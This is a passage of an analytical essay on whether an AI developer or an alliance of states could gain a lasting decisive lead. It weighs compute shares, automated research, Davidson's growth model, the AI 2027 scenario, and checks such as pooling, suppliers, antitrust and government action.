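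The model has only one developer, but its equations can be used to estimate how much extra chips would help in a race. When efficiency is the tighter constraint, research output eventually becomes proportional to compute. The time to an explosion is then proportional to 1/K^λ, where K is the compute that runs automated researchers and λ again allows for duplicated work. With λ at 0.6, a developer with a third of the leader's compute takes 1.9 times as long. At 1.46, the 2025 ratio of OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's, the follower takes 1.25 times as long, or 15 months if the leader takes a year.

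This calculation assumes that both developers start with the same methods and never copy each other. In an explosion, most of the progress comes near the end, so AI systems three months apart could differ greatly in ability. When capability is the tighter constraint, compute eventually stops affecting the speed of progress, which then depends on the number of human researchers. If there is no explosion and efficiency is the constraint, the lead settles at a fixed ratio.

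The model leaves out the compute that developers need for experiments and training, and the choice of how to divide chips between those uses and automated researchers. A shortage of compute for experiments could prevent an explosion that the model predicts. In the model, AI also never automates research completely, and better-than-human judgement about what to study counts only as a gain in efficiency. Full automation or such judgement could produce an explosion that the model rules out.

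Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion, but they think gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. By August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. But Anthropic also reported that Claude sessions spent about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, according to Pistillo and colleagues. So human attention may currently limit these loops more than the cost of running automated researchers does.

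An explosion would also end at some point. AI 2027 gives the example of research that would reach physical limits after another five to ten years at the normal pace. At 100 times that pace, it would reach them in 18 to 37 days. If followers could run the same loop, they would reach those limits some months later, and the leader's software advantage would disappear. The leader would have to use those months to gain something longer-lasting, such as control of most new chips or a military advantage.

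### Keeping compute from rivals

An exclusive contract would require a chip maker or cloud company to sell to one developer only. Large reservations could have much the same effect, since a cloud company can't rent out the same chips twice. But the leader would have to pay for what it reserved, even if it couldn't use it all. If the world's compute tripled in a year, a leader that started with 25 percent would have to reserve or contract for 62.5 percent of the new supply to limit everyone else to half the total, as in the dilution example.

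A leader that owned a cloud could refuse to rent chips to its rivals. Google, for instance, rents chips to both OpenAI and Anthropic while developing competing models. But a customer that Google turned away could try Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave. None of these companies owns more than about a quarter of the world's compute, so several would have to refuse the same customer to lock it out. Anthropic's long contracts with Google and Amazon would also protect it for years, though SpaceX could withdraw its chips much sooner.

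Only a government has restricted rivals' access to compute for several years. American export controls have helped keep China's share of compute small, though smuggling and renting compute abroad have weakened them. Chinese models have stayed no more than 14 months behind the record. A government can also favour a domestic company by speeding up its permits and power connections or by having its orders filled first.

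In AI 2027, China's government uses similar powers to pool compute. By mid-2026 it has devoted almost half the country's AI compute to a single group of developers, and it sends more than 80 percent of new chips to a central site. According to AI 2027's summary, the site eventually holds about 10 percent of the world's AI compute, roughly as much as one leading American laboratory. Even with that much compute, the Chinese project steals OpenBrain's model to keep up.

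### When a majority compounds

Tom Davidson considers what an economic lead could become in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If all economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson argues that after AGI an economy could turn its output into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. His illustration uses this equation:

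Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose one group of countries starts with 60 percent of world output and the rest with 40 percent, and each group's growth rate is proportional to its own output, with the same constant for both. By the time the first group's output has grown tenfold, the others' has grown 2.5-fold, and the first group has 86 percent of world output. When the first group's output has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 percent.

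The leader needs to start with more than half of world output, because the countries it leaves out could otherwise trade with one another and grow as a single, larger economy. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take it past half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose by the same factor, the American share would be about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

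He then considers several objections. No country makes everything it needs, and a sudden break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But the leader would keep its majority, and it could separate gradually or get better terms by threatening to separate. Members of a dominant group might also fear that others in the group would later exclude them, but a shared ideology or credible promises could hold the group together.

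Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. An American AI company could earn a great deal by selling its services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. German factories, for instance, would then build the new machines in Germany, and other countries could copy the technology. He concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest only if it made a concerted effort to stop the technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is an alliance led by the United States that extends its chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

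In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter who co-wrote AI 2027 argues that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed, so copying would fall far behind a country progressing 100 times faster than normal. Davidson replies that copying should speed up as much as invention if both sides have advanced AI. He accepts that followers might be unable to close a six-month gap by copying during a fast intelligence explosion. But he expects their AI to be almost as good as the leader's once the explosion ends, and thinks they may have many years to catch up while the leader is still building factories and robots.

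The other participant thinks the leader would be well into that industrial expansion by then. But although he expects early leads to be decisive, he thinks a large enough advantage in compute could overcome one. He withdraws one of his own examples, in which Israel has a six-month lead and 5 percent of the world's compute, because he concludes that the United States, with more than ten times as much compute, would catch up fairly quickly.

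Davidson also considers a single company. It would first monopolise the most advanced AI, perhaps by buying the vast majority of AI compute because its better algorithms let it pay more for each chip. It would then need more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If it began with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up, it would have to double its number of machines every month. Davidson at first expected each doubling to take about a year, but he later decided that AI at the end of a software explosion might make doubling faster. He calls the company's success plausible but unlikely.

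### What could stop a leader

Followers can pool their compute. By the December 2025 estimates, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had 1.6 times as much as OpenAI. Chips in different places are hard to combine for one large training run, but automated researchers can work in many data centres at once and share what they find. Pooling would therefore work best against a leader that relied on automated research, if the followers had models good enough to do that research. The followers would need time to negotiate, and even in AI 2027, where the Chinese government can order companies to cooperate, pooling takes about a year.

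Suppliers usually benefit from having several customers, since a single dominant buyer could push down their prices. They can also bargain with the leader. In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson suggests that ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with a follower. The other participant thinks the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff, pay its suppliers to switch or steal its data. ASML's bargaining position is strong with today's AI, but it would weaken if AI could quickly reproduce what the company knows.

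Even sellers who prefer to have several buyers also want the highest price, so they may not supply those buyers equally. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30 percent in 2026, and thinks the most likely cause was purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic. Higher prices make further growth more expensive for the leaders, but may drive out smaller developers first.

Competition law could block exclusive contracts or a merger that gave one company most of the market, but courts are slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024 and waited until September 2025 for the judge to decide on remedies. If the world's compute tripled every year, it would grow 243-fold in five years, about as long as that case took. Davidson expects his hypothetical company to fight antitrust cases while it lobbies the government and tries to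 make officials dependent on its services. Competition law could also delay a merger between followers.

Lenders limit how fast a leader can buy compute. The $950 billion purchase in the dilution example is more than six times the combined amount Anthropic raised in its bond sale and record share offering of late 2026. Lenders would also worry about lending so much to one borrower, whose chips would lose value if its models fell behind. But when lenders become cautious, as in autumn 2026, small followers suffer first.

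Governments can act faster than courts and have strong reasons to. As Forethought notes, a company that acquired enough industry to outgrow the world could also convert that industry into military power. In Tadepalli's model, a small intervention might be enough in some cases. At his central estimate, a rule that lowered the returns to efficiency by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion, although regulators have no reliable way to measure those returns.

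Government intervention could also turn a company's lead into a national one. Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to make a modest military lead decisive, for example in cyber operations, and that rivals might threaten or take pre-emptive action to stop it. In AI 2027, the American president considers nationalising OpenBrain in early 2027 but decides against it when his advisers warn that this would destroy what makes the company productive.

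### The most plausible route

Automated research is the route that these pressures would find hardest to stop. It could finish within months, mostly inside one company, and the leader wouldn't need to buy a larger share of the world's chips. By the time a court, a lender or a group of followers responded, the leader might already have its decisive capability.

For this route to work, returns to research would have to stay above 1 even after accounting for the compute needed for experiments, and no study has shown that they would. Rivals would also have to be unable to copy the leader's methods or to finish the same process soon afterwards. Extra compute would help the leader finish sooner, but at 2025 compute ratios its lead over the closest rivals would probably be a few months. The leader would then have to turn those months into a lasting advantage without its own government taking over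 or another state intervening.

These conditions are hardest to meet when compute tightly limits progress, because there wouldn't be enough chips for additional automated researchers to use. The leader would instead have to keep raising its share of compute. A company relying on revenue would need more than half of all new chips in a single year to double a 25 percent share, and everyone could see it happening.

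An alliance of states is the more plausible candidate in that case. It would need to hold most of the world's compute, keep it from outsiders for many years and stop its own companies from spreading the technology. The United States already has more than 70 percent of the compute supplied since 2022, but China's short lag suggests that the United States is far from stopping the spread of methods. If such an alliance did escape, the companies inside it would still compete with one another.
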